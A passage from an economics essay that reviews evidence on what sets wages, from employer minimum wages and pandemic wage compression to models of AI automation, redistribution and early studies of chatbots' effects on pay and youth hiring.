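In October 2018 Amazon set a $15 minimum for its American workers. In *Spillover Effects from Voluntary Employer Minimum Wages* (2021), Derenoncourt, Noelke and colleagues used millions of online job advertisements to see how other employers responded to this and to similar minimums at Walmart, Target, CVS and Costco. They concluded that these employers had raised pay, most often to exactly the wage the large company had announced.

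Derenoncourt and colleagues later found that a statistical error had produced the result. Suppose a café usually advertises jobs at $12 an hour but happens to post one at $10 just before Amazon's announcement. Its next advertisement will probably offer $12 again. If researchers classify employers by their pay just before the announcement, they will count the café as a low payer and mistake its return to normal for a response to Amazon. The effect disappeared once they corrected for this error.

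Payroll records contain much less of this noise. Derenoncourt and Weil used them and found essentially no change in other employers' pay in the six months after a large retailer's raise. This was true across all employers in the area, in industries that often exchange workers with the retailer, and among employers that had recently hired from it or lost workers to it. It was also true where the retailer had a large share of local jobs. The journal version, *Voluntary Minimum Wages* (2025), calls the effects small and often economically negligible.

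The reason seems to be that the raise did not leave other employers short of workers. The retailer's staff stayed longer, so fewer were available to other firms. But the retailer also needed fewer recruits, which left more people for other firms to hire. Those firms hired about as many people as before, at the same pay.

This may also explain why Detroit's other employers did not have to match Ford's pay in 1914. Ford's hiring and departures both fell by nearly 90% that year. Its rivals had far fewer experienced men leaving Ford to hire, but they also faced far less competition for newcomers.

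The study could have missed some responses. It follows most of the raises for only six months, and the rest for a year. It also compares places where the retailer had to raise pay a lot with places where it had to raise it only a little, so it would miss much of the response if a rival chain matched Amazon's $15 in every city at once. Derenoncourt and Weil warn against concluding that the raises had no national effect, since companies announced 23 new or higher minimums in 2021 alone and seemed to be trying to outbid each other for staff.

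Other labour markets may work differently. Derenoncourt and Weil cite Staiger and colleagues (2010), who found that when US veterans' hospitals raised nurses' pay by 1 per cent, neighbouring hospitals raised theirs by about 0.2 per cent. Nurses have fewer possible employers than shop assistants, much as black workers in Detroit had few alternatives to Ford.

### When every employer is short of workers

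After the pandemic lockdowns, many employers wanted more staff at the same time, so they took workers from one another. In *The Unexpected Compression*, Autor, Dube and McGrew (2023) used the US government's monthly household survey to study pay in this period. Between January 2020 and June 2023, real hourly pay at the 10th percentile, below which the lowest-paid tenth of workers fall, rose by 7.8 per cent. Pay at the 90th percentile grew much less.

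The narrowing reversed part of the growth in inequality since about 1980. Autor and colleagues estimated the share reversed at nearly 40 per cent in November 2023, about a quarter in an April 2024 draft, and about a third a month later.

If competition caused these gains, pay should have risen fastest where workers were hardest to find. Autor and colleagues ranked states by labour-market tightness, using a measure that combines unemployment with how often people move straight from one job to another. In 2021–23, pay for the lowest-paid quarter of workers grew about 5 percentage points a year faster in a state whose labour market was one standard deviation tighter. For everyone else the difference was about 2 points, which could have been chance.

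Higher legal minimum wages do not explain the pattern. Before the pandemic, low pay gained on mid-level pay only in states with minimums above the federal level. After 2020 it gained just as fast in the other states. Unions do not explain it either, because the unionised share of American workers was falling.

Most of the narrowing came from people who changed employers rather than from raises for those who stayed. This fits the idea that employers had been able to underpay workers who did not look elsewhere, and lost some of that power when better jobs became easy to find. The direct evidence that employers lost power is weaker. Among young workers without a college education in low-paying industries, the quit elasticity rose from 0.64 to 1.23, but if nothing had really changed, there was still about a 10 per cent chance of seeing a change that large. Most of the other estimated increases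 could more easily have arisen by chance.

Autor and colleagues found a similar pattern when they measured tightness by unemployment alone, leaving out job changes, which often bring higher pay in any market. The effect of low unemployment on the pay of the bottom quarter was about three times as strong in 2021–23 as over the previous four decades.

Dube, in *The Wage Compression that Persisted*, extended the figures to November 2025 and found that low-paid workers had kept most of their gains relative to everyone else. But real pay at the 10th percentile barely grew in 2025 as the labour market cooled, which is what the competitive explanation predicts. It is still unclear whether low-paid workers would keep their gains in a recession.

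### When one firm does well

A patent can make one firm much more profitable without changing what its workers could earn elsewhere. In a perfectly competitive labour market, the firm would hire more people at the going wage and its owners would keep the profit. Kline, Petkova and colleagues (2018), in *Who Profits from Patents?*, tested this by linking patent applications to the tax records of American firms and their workers. They compared firms whose valuable applications the patent office initially allowed with firms whose applications it initially rejected.

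Workers received about 30 cents of every extra dollar of surplus that a patent created. Ford workers' share was between 24 and 59 per cent, depending on what counts as the surplus. The gains from patents went mainly to men and to the better-paid half of the workforce, and the share was about twice as large for workers who had been at the firm since it applied for the patent. Starting pay did not change, although the firms hired more people.

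The workers whose earnings rose also became less likely to leave, so Kline and colleagues think the firms were paying to keep senior workers who would have been expensive to replace. If so, much of this rent-sharing resembles competition for workers the firm already has. An experienced engineer can ask for a share of the profits because leaving would put those profits at risk, while the firm can replace a new recruit at the going wage.

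By contrast, Ford's raise favoured unskilled men who were easy to replace. Employers' fear of losing particular workers therefore explains the patent results much better than it explains the five-dollar day.

Comparing allowed and rejected applications is not quite an experiment, because a firm that wins approval at the first attempt may have better inventions or managers. Kline and colleagues also had to predict which patents would be valuable, using stock-market reactions to other patents. Firms that rely on inventions depend more than most on what their senior staff know, so supermarket workers might get a smaller share.

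### Campaigns for higher pay

The effect of collective threats on wages is still as hard to study as it was at Ford. In 2012 the Service Employees International Union and its allies started the "Fight for $15", a campaign for higher pay and union representation in fast food, retail and similar industries. Union organisers had long targeted Walmart and later targeted Amazon, and both companies introduced company-wide minimum wages. Derenoncourt and Weil list fear of unions among the possible motives, along with labour shortages, a wish to keep better workers and the expectation that legal minimums would soon rise anyway, but they did not test which mattered most.

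The campaign's effect through the law is easier to see. Derenoncourt and Weil report that other writers credit the campaign with the $15 minimums that several local governments adopted. Autor and colleagues found that between 2015 and 2019, when a state raised its minimum wage by 10 per cent, pay at the 10th percentile there rose by about 4 per cent. Pay in the upper half did not respond, as we would expect if the minimum wage caused the rise. This is good evidence that social pressure can raise low pay, at least when it leads to a law that binds every employer.

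Union contracts may also affect pay at firms that don't sign them. Derenoncourt and Weil contrast their results with Bassier (2022), who found that pay set by collective agreements did spread to other employers. A collective agreement can cover many companies, while a retailer's voluntary minimum covers only one, and workers elsewhere may use the agreement as a standard in their own bargaining. The difference matters for Ford because the five-dollar day was a company policy, while the 1941 contract was part of a wave of agreements across the car industry.

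### The split between wages and profits

Labour's share of American national income has fallen since the early 1980s. In *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis*, Stansbury and Summers (2020) argue that this happened mainly because workers lost bargaining power. Summers had co-written the efficiency-wage study of Ford, which suggested that Ford's workers received a share of the company's rents. He and Stansbury argue that many American workers have since lost their share of their employers' rents.

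Stansbury and Summers, in *Declining worker power versus rising monopoly power*, argue that income shifted from workers to owners because unions in private companies shrank, the minimum wage lost value to inflation, shareholders became more demanding, and managers became more ruthless about costs.

The main rival explanation is that companies gained monopoly power over their customers. Both explanations predict higher profits and a lower labour share, but only monopoly power predicts higher prices and fewer jobs. Suppose the ten-man workshop, which takes in $50 a day and pays $25 in wages, becomes the only one in town. Its owner can raise prices, but he will then sell less and need fewer men. Now suppose the workshop still has competitors, but its workers lose some bargaining power and accept $2.20 a day instead of $2.50. The labour share falls from 50 to 44 per cent and the owner earns $3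 more a day, but he has no reason to raise prices or dismiss anyone.

American unemployment and inflation both fell substantially over the period. Stansbury and Summers argue that this is consistent with a loss of worker power but hard to reconcile with rising monopoly power.

Another possibility is that machines replaced workers, so that more income went to pay for the machines. *Declining Labor and Capital Shares* (Barkai 2020) estimated the share of business income needed to cover the cost of capital. That share did not rise to offset labour's loss. Pure profit, the income left after paying for labour and capital, increased by a large amount. This counts against the simplest version of the machine explanation, but it doesn't show whether companies overcharged their customers or underpaid their workers, because either would raise pure profit. The estimate also depends on measuring capital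 correctly, because the return on any capital that the statistics miss will look like pure profit.

Stansbury and Summers have evidence from many parts of the economy, but most of it is trends over the same forty years. Trade, technology and central bank policy also changed during that time, and some of these changes may have weakened unions. In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, Bivens and Zipperer (2024) argue that a similar problem affects research on wage inequality. Economists who assume that labour markets are competitive have to explain any large change in relative pay by supply and demand, so they tend to infer that technology must have changed demand. Those who start from employers' power look for changes in unions, laws and policy instead. Bivens and Zipperer are in the second group, and their conclusions depend just as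 much on where they start.

### Why the forces are hard to separate

Tight labour markets help workers who bargain as well as workers who leave. Each of the workshop's ten men could get $2 elsewhere, and the workshop had $3.50 available to pay each man, so a one-third share of the $1.50 surplus brought their pay to $2.50. If other employers start offering $2.30, the surplus falls to $1.20, and the same one-third share brings their pay to $2.70. Their pay has risen although none of them has left and their bargaining strength, measured by their share of the surplus, is unchanged. An economist who saw only the raise could attribute it to competition or to bargaining.

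Competition for workers and bargaining power were hard to separate during the pandemic. Autor and colleagues point out that government payments left many households with more savings, which may have allowed workers to hold out for better offers. Savings strengthen workers in a dispute, as Adam Smith recognised, but they also make it easier to quit and look for another job.

Competition is still the best-supported explanation of general wage growth. Low pay rose fastest where workers were hardest to find, whether or not the state had raised its minimum wage. A raise at one large retailer did almost nothing for workers elsewhere. But competition does not guarantee that pay keeps up with output. Bivens and Zipperer report that since the late 1970s only the top tenth of American earners have had raises close to productivity growth. They think long periods of high unemployment are part of the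 reason, and point to the late 1990s, when unemployment was low and most workers' pay grew well despite rapid technological change.

Under full competition, similar workers in similar jobs would earn the same everywhere, so pay gaps between firms need another explanation. Many of the gaps come from differences in skill. Autor and colleagues cite an estimate by Card and colleagues (2022) that only about a fifth of the variation in pay between industries reflects differences in what employers pay similar workers. The best-supported explanations for that part are that some employers profit from paying more, as the warehouses did, and that profitable firms pay more to keep workers they cannot easily replace. These explanations overlap, and in both cases the employer may be acting in its own interest.

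Declining worker power is the most convincing single explanation for the split between wages and profits, because it fits low unemployment and low inflation as well as high profits. But the evidence is weaker than for the other two questions, because economists can compare fifty warehouses or fifty states in the same year but have only one American economy in which to study the decline of unions.

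## What each explanation predicts about gains from AI

Suppose new AI software raises an office worker's marginal product from $200 to $300 a day. If she left, she would get $150 a day from another job or from relief. Her share of the extra $100 depends on what sets her pay.

Under full competition she receives all of it. Her pay goes from $200 to $300, because an employer who offered less would lose her to one who offered a little more. Rival offers also raise her outside option, so the $150 no longer affects her pay. If her employer has monopsony power and the elasticity of labour supply to the firm, $e$, is 3, the employer pays her three quarters of her marginal product, so her pay goes from $150 to $225.

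If she bargains alone for 30 per cent of the surplus, her pay rises from $165 to $195, and the employer keeps $70 of the extra $100. If the software also made her more useful to other employers, raising her outside option to $225, her pay would rise to $247.50 with the same share of the surplus.

An employer who pays an efficiency wage to prevent slacking may not raise a worker's pay at all. The necessary premium does not depend on how much she produces, so if $15 above her outside option was enough before, it is enough now, and she still earns $165. She gains more if higher pay itself increases output, as it did in the warehouses. If 1 per cent more pay brings half a per cent more output and $e$ is 3, her pay under the warehouse formula rises from $175 to $262.50.

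Workers who act together bargain over the average product. If this rises from $250 to $375 a day, after the cost of materials and capital, a 30 per cent share of the surplus raises their pay from $180 to $217.50.

All these workers gain or lose nothing, because the software made each of them more useful. Now suppose the software does part of their work instead. The average product rises to $350, but the marginal product falls to $140, because the office could manage almost as well with one person fewer. If no other office has the software, workers can still get $150 elsewhere. The office then sheds staff until losing one more person would reduce output by at least $150. If every office installs the software, outside options fall as well. The last column of the table shows the case where they fall in the same proportion as the marginal product, to $105.

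| What sets pay | Before AI | Marginal product rises to $300 | Marginal product falls to $140 everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full competition | $200 | $300 | $140 |
| Monopsony, with $e$ of 3 | $150 | $225 | $105 |
| Efficiency wage, with a $15 premium | $165 | $165 | $120 |
| Bargaining alone for a 30% share | $165 | $195 | $115.50 |
| Bargaining together for a 30% share | $180 | $217.50 | $178.50 |

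Only the workers who bargain together keep roughly their old pay when the marginal product falls, and even their share of the net product drops from 72 to 51 per cent. At a wage of $178.50 a day, the office also loses $38.50 a day on the last person it employs, so it will cut staff unless the agreement protects jobs as well as pay.

A large gain at a single firm may not raise wages. If one firm's marginal product rises to $300 but it can hire anyone it wants at the going wage of $200, it keeps paying $200. It hires until one more person would add only $200, and its owners keep the profit. Its staff share in the gain only if they have something to bargain with, as the senior staff in the study of American patents did.

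### A smaller share of a larger output

Many people fear that AI will lower wages by shrinking the labour share. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that a shrinking share is more likely to raise them. The average wage equals the labour share multiplied by output per worker:

$$w = \lambda\,\frac{Y}{L}$$

Automation can lower $\lambda$ and raise $Y/L$ at the same time. If workers produce $50 an hour and get 60 per cent of it, they earn $30. If their share falls to 57 per cent, they still earn more than $30 as long as output rises above $52.63 an hour.

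Autor and Kausik prove that, for a given amount of capital per worker, there is a labour share that maximises wages. Further automation raises wages while the labour share is above that level and lowers them once it is below. They estimate that the share is still above that level in all twelve rich countries they studied. They find that in the United States a 1 per cent fall in the labour share raises the average wage by 2.4 per cent, and that the falling share produced about 16 per cent of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

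That is a very large effect. In the example above, the fall in labour's share from 60 to 57 per cent would raise pay from $30 to about $34, which requires 19 per cent more output per hour from the same amount of capital. The estimate also depends on the units of capital, because the formula uses the logarithm of capital per hour worked. If they had measured capital in thousands of dollars instead of dollars and kept the same fitted parameter, the formula would have shown a falling labour share reducing American wages. The theorem is therefore more convincing than the 16 per cent estimate.

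The theorem assumes competitive markets. Autor and Kausik say that if the labour share falls because firms gain market power or take rents from workers, wages fall and no extra output makes up for it. Stansbury and Summers attribute the decline in the American labour share to such a loss of worker power. A fall in the labour share can therefore come with higher or lower wages, depending on its cause. Even in competitive markets, the theorem concerns the average wage, and some workers may lose.

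In *Book review*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith uses historical examples to defend the competition explanation against Acemoglu and Johnson's 2023 book *Power and Progress*. Acemoglu and Johnson blame machines that replaced workers for the stagnation of British wages in the early Industrial Revolution. Noah Smith replies that Chinese and Bangladeshi garment workers used later versions of the same machines while their wages rose fast. He also quotes the historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that British output per worker rose by only about 16 per cent between 1770 and 1820, and real wages by about 12 per cent. If those figures are right, employers withheld little from workers, because output per worker had grown little.

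Crafts's figures are strong evidence against the idea that employers took most of the gains across the whole economy. The comparison with Asia is weaker, because a machine's effect on wages depends partly on what the workers were doing before it arrived. Asian garment factories drew many people out of worse-paid work, whereas Britain's power looms competed with weavers who had once earned well.

Noah Smith also objects that the book defines power too broadly, as the ability to achieve one's objectives. If two people want the same loaf, this definition implies that whoever gets it had the power, so no outcome could count against the theory. The bargaining formula has a similar weakness, since almost any wage fits some bargaining share. A claim about power needs separate evidence, such as whether workers could stop production or whether employers had agreed not to compete for them.

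### What changed Ricardo's mind

In 1819 David Ricardo told the House of Commons that machinery "did not lessen the demand for labor". Two years later he added a chapter to his *Principles* saying he had changed his mind. He also wrote in a letter that if machines could do all the work people did, "there would be no demand for labor". Acemoglu and Johnson think the troubles of Britain's handloom weavers probably persuaded him.

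Machines had at first helped the weavers. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours in the early 1700s and 300 hours by about 1795. Weaving all the cheap yarn required more workers, and many former spinners took up handlooms. In the best years weavers are said to have earned 40 shillings for a four-day week. Then the power loom automated weaving too, and no other industry was growing fast enough to employ the weavers. Their weekly pay fell from 20 shillings in 1806 to just over 8 in 1820, not adjusted for prices. Pay in the cotton factories stayed at about 10 shillings, although the industry was booming.

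Power looms cannot have caused the whole fall. In 1813 Britain had about 2,400 of them and some 212,000 handloom weavers, and the early power looms were hardly faster than handlooms. Yet rates for weaving had been falling since about 1800. The trade was easy to learn, and the number of weavers had roughly doubled since 1788, so much of the early fall probably came from competition among weavers.

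Employers' power also mattered. Acemoglu and Johnson cite reports that factory owners agreed not to hire people who had quit another employer in the area, much as Detroit's employers later did. The government did not enforce the laws against combinations when employers broke them. Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that workers share in productivity growth only if new technology creates enough demand for labour, through new tasks or growth in related industries, and workers have enough power to claim part of the gain. They think Britain met both conditions in the second half of the nineteenth century, when railways and heavy industry created new kinds of work while unions and the right to vote spread.

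Because the two changes came at about the same time, the British record cannot show that growth in demand would have failed to raise wages without unions. The weavers' case does show that a booming industry can pay its workers less when machines and new recruits compete for their jobs. Acemoglu and Johnson worry that firms will use AI mainly to automate existing tasks and watch their staff. They would prefer that firms use it to give people better information for solving problems, which would raise the marginal product of labour.

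Ricardo's later fears also proved too gloomy. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, points out in Patel's *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, a podcast interview, that machines did take over much of the work Ricardo knew. As goods became cheaper, people spent the savings on services, and the share of prime-age Americans with a job in 2026 was close to its record high. But that recovery came over two centuries, too slowly to help weavers in the 1820s.

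Bivens and Zipperer put more weight on power than Acemoglu and Johnson do. They regard technology as largely neutral and think the balance of power in the labour market decides who gains from it. Their best example is the "black box" in a lorry. Trucking companies first installed these devices to check that drivers took their rest breaks, and later used them to avoid paying for time when the lorry was not moving. Drivers with a strong union could have used the same records to claim pay for the hours spent queueing at ports.

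Cheaper monitoring can also reduce an efficiency wage. If AI makes a slacker four times as likely to get caught, the office worker's $15 premium falls to $3.75, and her pay drops from $165 to $153.75 even if she produces just as much. A union could resist that cut, as Bivens and Zipperer argue.

Bivens and Zipperer's wider optimism depends on AI resembling earlier technology. They cite a study by Autor and Salomons, which found that a 1 per cent rise in one sector's productivity reduced that sector's employment by about 0.1 per cent but increased employment elsewhere by more. They also wrote in 2024 that the most hopeful forecasts had AI adding about one percentage point a year to productivity growth. That would return growth to the pace the United States sustained for decades after the Second World War, when unemployment was lower than in recent decades. Both arguments assume that people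 who lose one kind of work can find another that AI does not also do. Bivens and Zipperer admit that AI could be different, though they saw no evidence of this when they wrote.

### Which of Ford's conditions carry over

Ford had large profits it could share with its workers in 1914. Companies that use AI could be in the same position if they own systems or data that rivals cannot copy. But large profits do not by themselves raise pay, as Ford's wages in 1913 showed.

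Ford's linked production also let a few men hold up many others. Something similar could happen when AI does all but one step of a job. If software drafts fifty contracts a day and a lawyer has to approve each one, the lawyer's absence holds up all fifty. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models this kind of transition. When software improves in jumps, workers whose tasks it cannot yet do may earn a large premium, because the rest of the work can't be finished without them. The premium disappears as soon as the software can do their last remaining task. Far fewer people might be in this position than on Ford's lines, where almost anyone could cause a delay.

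Ford could easily replace its men, but it would have struggled to end a slowdown that way, because the new men would soon have joined in. An employer that can run more copies of a program instead of hiring people does not have this problem. Replacing workers remains costly where the work depends on knowledge that nobody has written down, or where customers want to deal with a particular person.

In 1913 Ford's men could also leave for other jobs in Detroit, and tens of thousands did. AI could weaken that option because it affects many occupations at once. Even a technology that affects only one occupation can hurt its workers. In the Patel interview, Imas describes how automatic exchanges replaced American telephone operators between 1920 and 1940. The operators found other work, but at lower pay.

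### When AI can do the whole job

AI that can replace workers weakens competition for workers and their bargaining power at the same time. In the past, one could partly make up for the lack of the other. Workers could do without a union when labour was scarce, and a union could defend wages when jobs were scarce.

Suppose software can do all the office worker's tasks for $130 a day, including the cost of checking its mistakes. No employer will then pay her more than $130, however many compete for her. If her only alternative is relief at $100, she and her employer bargain over the $30 difference. Her 30 per cent share brings her pay to $109.

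Striking together with her colleagues no longer helps. The office can replace each of them for $130, so they still have only $30 each to bargain over, even though the average product is $350. The employer also wouldn't pay her more than $130 to stop her slacking. Pay in every row of the earlier table would therefore be capped at $130.

If a law set a minimum wage of $180, the office would use the software instead. Public opinion and politics could still help her by restricting the office's use of software to replace her, or by giving her income that does not depend on the job. Of the forces in the earlier sections, only social pressure, acting through the law, can work even when employers do not need workers.

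The $130 cost could also rise. If every office wants the software, the computers that run it may become scarce and expensive, which would raise the limit on her pay.

### Wages under full automation

Restrepo applies the argument to the extreme case of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do all economically valuable work, given enough computing capacity, or "compute". In his model, some work, which might include energy and food production, is a bottleneck, meaning the economy cannot keep growing unless more of it gets done or its price rises without limit. As compute grows, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work. People may work alongside it or keep other jobs, such as crafts or hospitality, but nobody earns more than the cost of the compute that would replace them.

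This does not make wages zero, because compute has other uses. Suppose it takes 10 units of compute to do one person's work and each unit produces $20 a day. A person then earns $200 a day. An economy with 100 people and 1,000 units of compute produces $40,000 a day, half of which goes to workers. If compute grows to 99,000 units, the economy produces $2 million a day. Each worker still earns $200 a day, but workers' share of output falls to 1 per cent.

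Restrepo also shows that total wages would be no lower than before AGI. If a representative group of workers moved to a separate zone and produced everything in the old way, they would earn what they used to. If the AGI economy paid them less than that in total, moving them would increase output, and in a competitive economy that gain would already have been made. Some workers could still lose while others gain, and the proof assumes that skill and compute are the only scarce inputs. If the workers in the zone also needed land, they would have to outbid the AGI economy for it.

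Restrepo's own figures imply that the labour share would not vanish soon. He estimates that the world's computers perform about $10^{21}$ operations a second and a human brain between $10^{16}$ and $10^{18}$, so the computers could match at most about 100,000 brains. But many jobs may need far less computing than a whole brain does, and the world's computing power is growing quickly.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, shows what happens when land is scarce. He writes output as

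$$Y = A\,L^{a}K^{b}Z^{c}, \qquad a+b+c=1$$

where $A$ is technology, $L$ is labour including AI workers, $K$ is capital and $Z$ is land or another resource that investment cannot increase. If labour and capital both grow by a factor $g$ while technology and land stay the same, the wage is multiplied by $g^{-c}$.

The result depends heavily on $c$, the share of income that goes to natural resources. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, put it at about 5 per cent worldwide. At that share, a thousandfold expansion cuts wages by 29 per cent, which a 41 per cent improvement in technology would offset. If the share were 50 per cent, the same expansion would cut wages by 97 per cent. Trammell and Patel expect the share to rise towards 100 per cent eventually if robot factories and solar panels fill the planet, but they think it may stay low for a long time.

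Wages could fall faster if AI workers multiplied before there was enough other capital for them to use. Barnett notes that the world's computing capacity doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge undertaking. With $a$ at 0.6, multiplying labour by 100 while capital and technology stayed the same would cut wages by 84 per cent. Barnett expects faster innovation to offset such losses for some time, perhaps many years, but thinks it must slow as it approaches physical limits.

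He guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. The model does not produce these odds. The 20-year figure in particular assumes that AGI arrives soon and multiplies much faster than capital and technology improve.

Under Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, people can still gain by doing the work they are least bad at relative to AI and trading for the rest, even if AI is better at everything. Many people offer this as a reason not to worry. Barnett accepts the theory, but it guarantees only that some work is worth doing, not that the work will pay enough to live on.

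In the old subsistence theory, wages had a floor because a shortage of workers eventually pushed pay back up. If AI can do all the work, that floor becomes the cost of running the AI, which may be less than the cost of feeding a person.

### Paying for a human being

Some work might keep its value because customers want a person to do it. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by the economist Philip Trammell, shows how even a mild preference of this kind could keep the labour share high. Suppose people's satisfaction from machine-made goods $K$ and human services $L$ is

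$$u = 10\,(1-e^{-K}) + (1-e^{-L})$$

Machine-made goods can provide ten times as much total satisfaction as human services, but people eventually have enough of them. Prices depend on how much people value one more unit, so machine-made goods become very cheap as $K$ grows, and spending shifts to human services such as performances by singers and athletes. With $L$ fixed at 1, people spend 9 per cent of their income on these services when $K$ is 1, 52 per cent when it is 5 and 99 per cent when it is 10.

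Trammell nevertheless thinks the labour share will probably fall towards zero. The example assumes that machines only make more of the same goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would one day have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their income on songs. Instead, people invented new things to buy, such as cars and smartphones. Arts, entertainment and recreation now make up 1.1 per cent of American output, and wages in that sector make up less than 0.6 per cent.

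Human services also take up the customer's time. Someone who spends the evening at a concert cannot spend it on entertainment that AI has invented. If the AI entertainment is good enough, even a free concert may not be worth attending.

Imas is less sure, because the human part of a job need not be a performance. A doctor might leave the paperwork and diagnosis to AI but still deliver the news and comfort the patient. In one of his experiments, people paid much more for a unique art print when a person had made it than when AI had. When they learned there were 500 copies, they paid much less for the human-made print but the same for the AI print. People may therefore be paying for a connection with a particular person, which would be hard to supply on a large scale. Imas says nobody has yet measured how much customers would pay to keep a person involved across the whole range of jobs.

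### Income from ownership and transfers

Barnett stresses that people could live well on dividends, government payments or charity even if their wages were too low to buy enough food. High output would not guarantee this, because it would also depend on who owns the machines and what governments do with the income from them.

Ownership mattered less in the past because capital and labour needed each other. As Trammell and Patel put it, hammers lose value and hands gain it when there are too few hands to use the hammers. So when the rich accumulated capital, the return on it fell and wages rose. Machines that need no workers would end this, and most income would go to the machines' owners. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42 per cent owned no stocks in 2022. Owning a house might not help much, because an ordinary house contributes nothing to an automated economy.

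Ford's profit-sharing gave the men no ownership, and the payments stopped when a man lost his job. A worker who owned shares in the company would have kept receiving dividends after a machine replaced him. Under full automation, owning shares could determine whether a person has an income.

Governments could instead tax capital and distribute the proceeds. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and distributing what it earns. Trammell and Patel favour a progressive tax on capital. They argue that redistribution would in one respect be easier than now, because governments would no longer need to let people keep a large part of their earnings to keep them working. But once factories no longer needed a skilled local workforce, owners could more easily move their investments to countries with lower taxes, so the tax would need international agreement.

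The hardest period for workers might come before full automation. If AI does a $200-a-day job for $20, the $180 saved each day could cover most of the worker's loss. If AI does it for $195, the worker loses just as much but only $5 is saved. Patel asked Trammell about this possibility, which the researcher Molly Kinder calls the "messy middle". Trammell thought it possible but unlikely to last, because technology able to replace so many people would probably also make the economy grow quickly.

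Redistribution also requires people to keep political power after employers stop needing them. One explanation for the spread of democracy is that industry gathered workers together and let them disrupt production, so the rich had to share power. If that is right, AI could weaken workers' votes as well as their strikes. Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive, but only if people maintain it deliberately, much as office workers go to the gym because their jobs no longer keep them fit.

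## Who has gained from AI so far

Denmark has the best records of what happens to pay when office workers start using AI. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 people there on how they used AI chatbots at work. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) links their answers to government records of their pay and hours. The respondents came from 7,000 workplaces and eleven occupations in which chatbots can save time, including accounting, teaching, journalism and software development.

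Users reported saving an average of 2.8 per cent of their working hours and estimated how much chatbots had changed their earnings. Humlum and Vestergaard used these two answers to calculate *pass-through*, the share of a worker's productivity gain that reaches her pay. They put it at 3 to 7 per cent, with the higher figure applying where employers encouraged staff to use chatbots. For someone earning $1,000 a week, the average time saving is worth $28 a week, and her weekly pay rises by between 84 cents and $1.96.

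Workers usually get more than this. In the American patent study they received about 30 per cent of the extra surplus. Humlum and Vestergaard cite Swedish estimates of 26 per cent when the gain belongs to the worker and 10 per cent when it belongs to the firm.

However, the 3 to 7 per cent estimate is based on what people said about their own pay, and estimates from pay records are much less precise. Humlum and Vestergaard used the records to compare chatbot users with similar non-users before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Their revised paper, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), follows earnings to December 2024 and rules out an average effect above 2 per cent. If users really gained 2.8 per cent, a pass-through of about 70 per cent would still be possible. The main text of the revised paper no longer includes the 3 to 7 per cent estimate.

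The heaviest users provide better evidence that time savings did little to raise pay. People who said they saved more than an hour a day had no detectable rise in earnings either. Almost 98 per cent of all users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings.

Chatbot users earned more than similar non-users, by about 9 per cent where the employer encouraged chatbots and 4 per cent where it did not. But they already earned more before ChatGPT existed, so a comparison of pay in 2024 alone would make the gap look like a gain from AI.

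### Why the saved time did not raise pay

Under full competition, a worker would get a raise for gains she made by her own efforts, but she would have to bargain for a share of the gains from her employer's software and training. In Denmark, neither workers who used AI on their own nor those whose employers supported its use gained. The way pay was set made no visible difference either. Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect for teachers, who have central collective agreements, or for software developers, who mostly negotiate for themselves, though estimates for single occupations are imprecise.

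There may have been little gain to share. About 85 per cent of users put at least some of the time they saved into other tasks, and some of those tasks existed only because of the chatbots. Roughly a third of the new AI-related work was checking the AI's output or making sure that people used it properly. Teachers reported spending time detecting homework that a chatbot had written. An employer gains little if AI saves one employee an hour of writing but another has to spend an hour checking the result.

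Evidence from firms is similar. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a study by Yotzov and colleagues (2026), who found that generative AI was widespread among firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia but that managers saw limited effects on productivity or employment. If output has hardly risen, we can learn little from low pass-through to wages about who would get the money once it does.

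Another possibility is that the gains are real but give other employers no reason to bid for the workers who make them. An employer cannot easily see how well an applicant uses a chatbot, and its current staff can use the same one. Skill with a chatbot would then raise a worker's output without improving the offers she could get elsewhere.

A comparison of users with non-users would also miss any raise that both groups received. If chatbots had made accountants more valuable, competition might have raised every accountant's pay. That does not seem to have happened, because 99.5 per cent of non-users reported no effect on their earnings, and the eleven occupations' share of all Danish earnings stayed at about 20 per cent.

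The results come from an early period, when people used AI very unevenly. Only 7 per cent of workers used chatbots daily where employers did nothing to promote them, compared with 28 per cent where employers encouraged their use, supplied a company version and trained staff. Most AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves arrived after the records end.

Studies that compare whole occupations disagree even about the direction of AI's effect on pay. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) reports that earnings rose in the occupations most exposed to language models, the technology behind chatbots, with little or no effect on unemployment. Edlich and Slok, of the investment firm Apollo, found the opposite for pay in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026). They compared 321 American occupations between 2015 and 2025 by how much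 people used the AI model Claude for each occupation's tasks.

Edlich and Slok describe their result as a 6.7 per cent decline in real wage growth, and put the total loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers. That is about $4,800 each, or 6.7 per cent of a $72,000 salary, so the percentage seems to refer to the level of pay rather than its growth rate. They conclude that firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding wages down. I doubt that AI caused most of the loss. Their estimate for service workers, a loss of 24.3 per cent, is very large for a technology that had been in wide use for two or three years. Dube also found that low-paid Americans kept most of their pandemic gains relative to other workers over the same period.

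### Fewer jobs for young workers

The effects on hiring are easier to see. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a large American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. The two most exposed groups therefore had 19 per cent fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others (89 for every 110).

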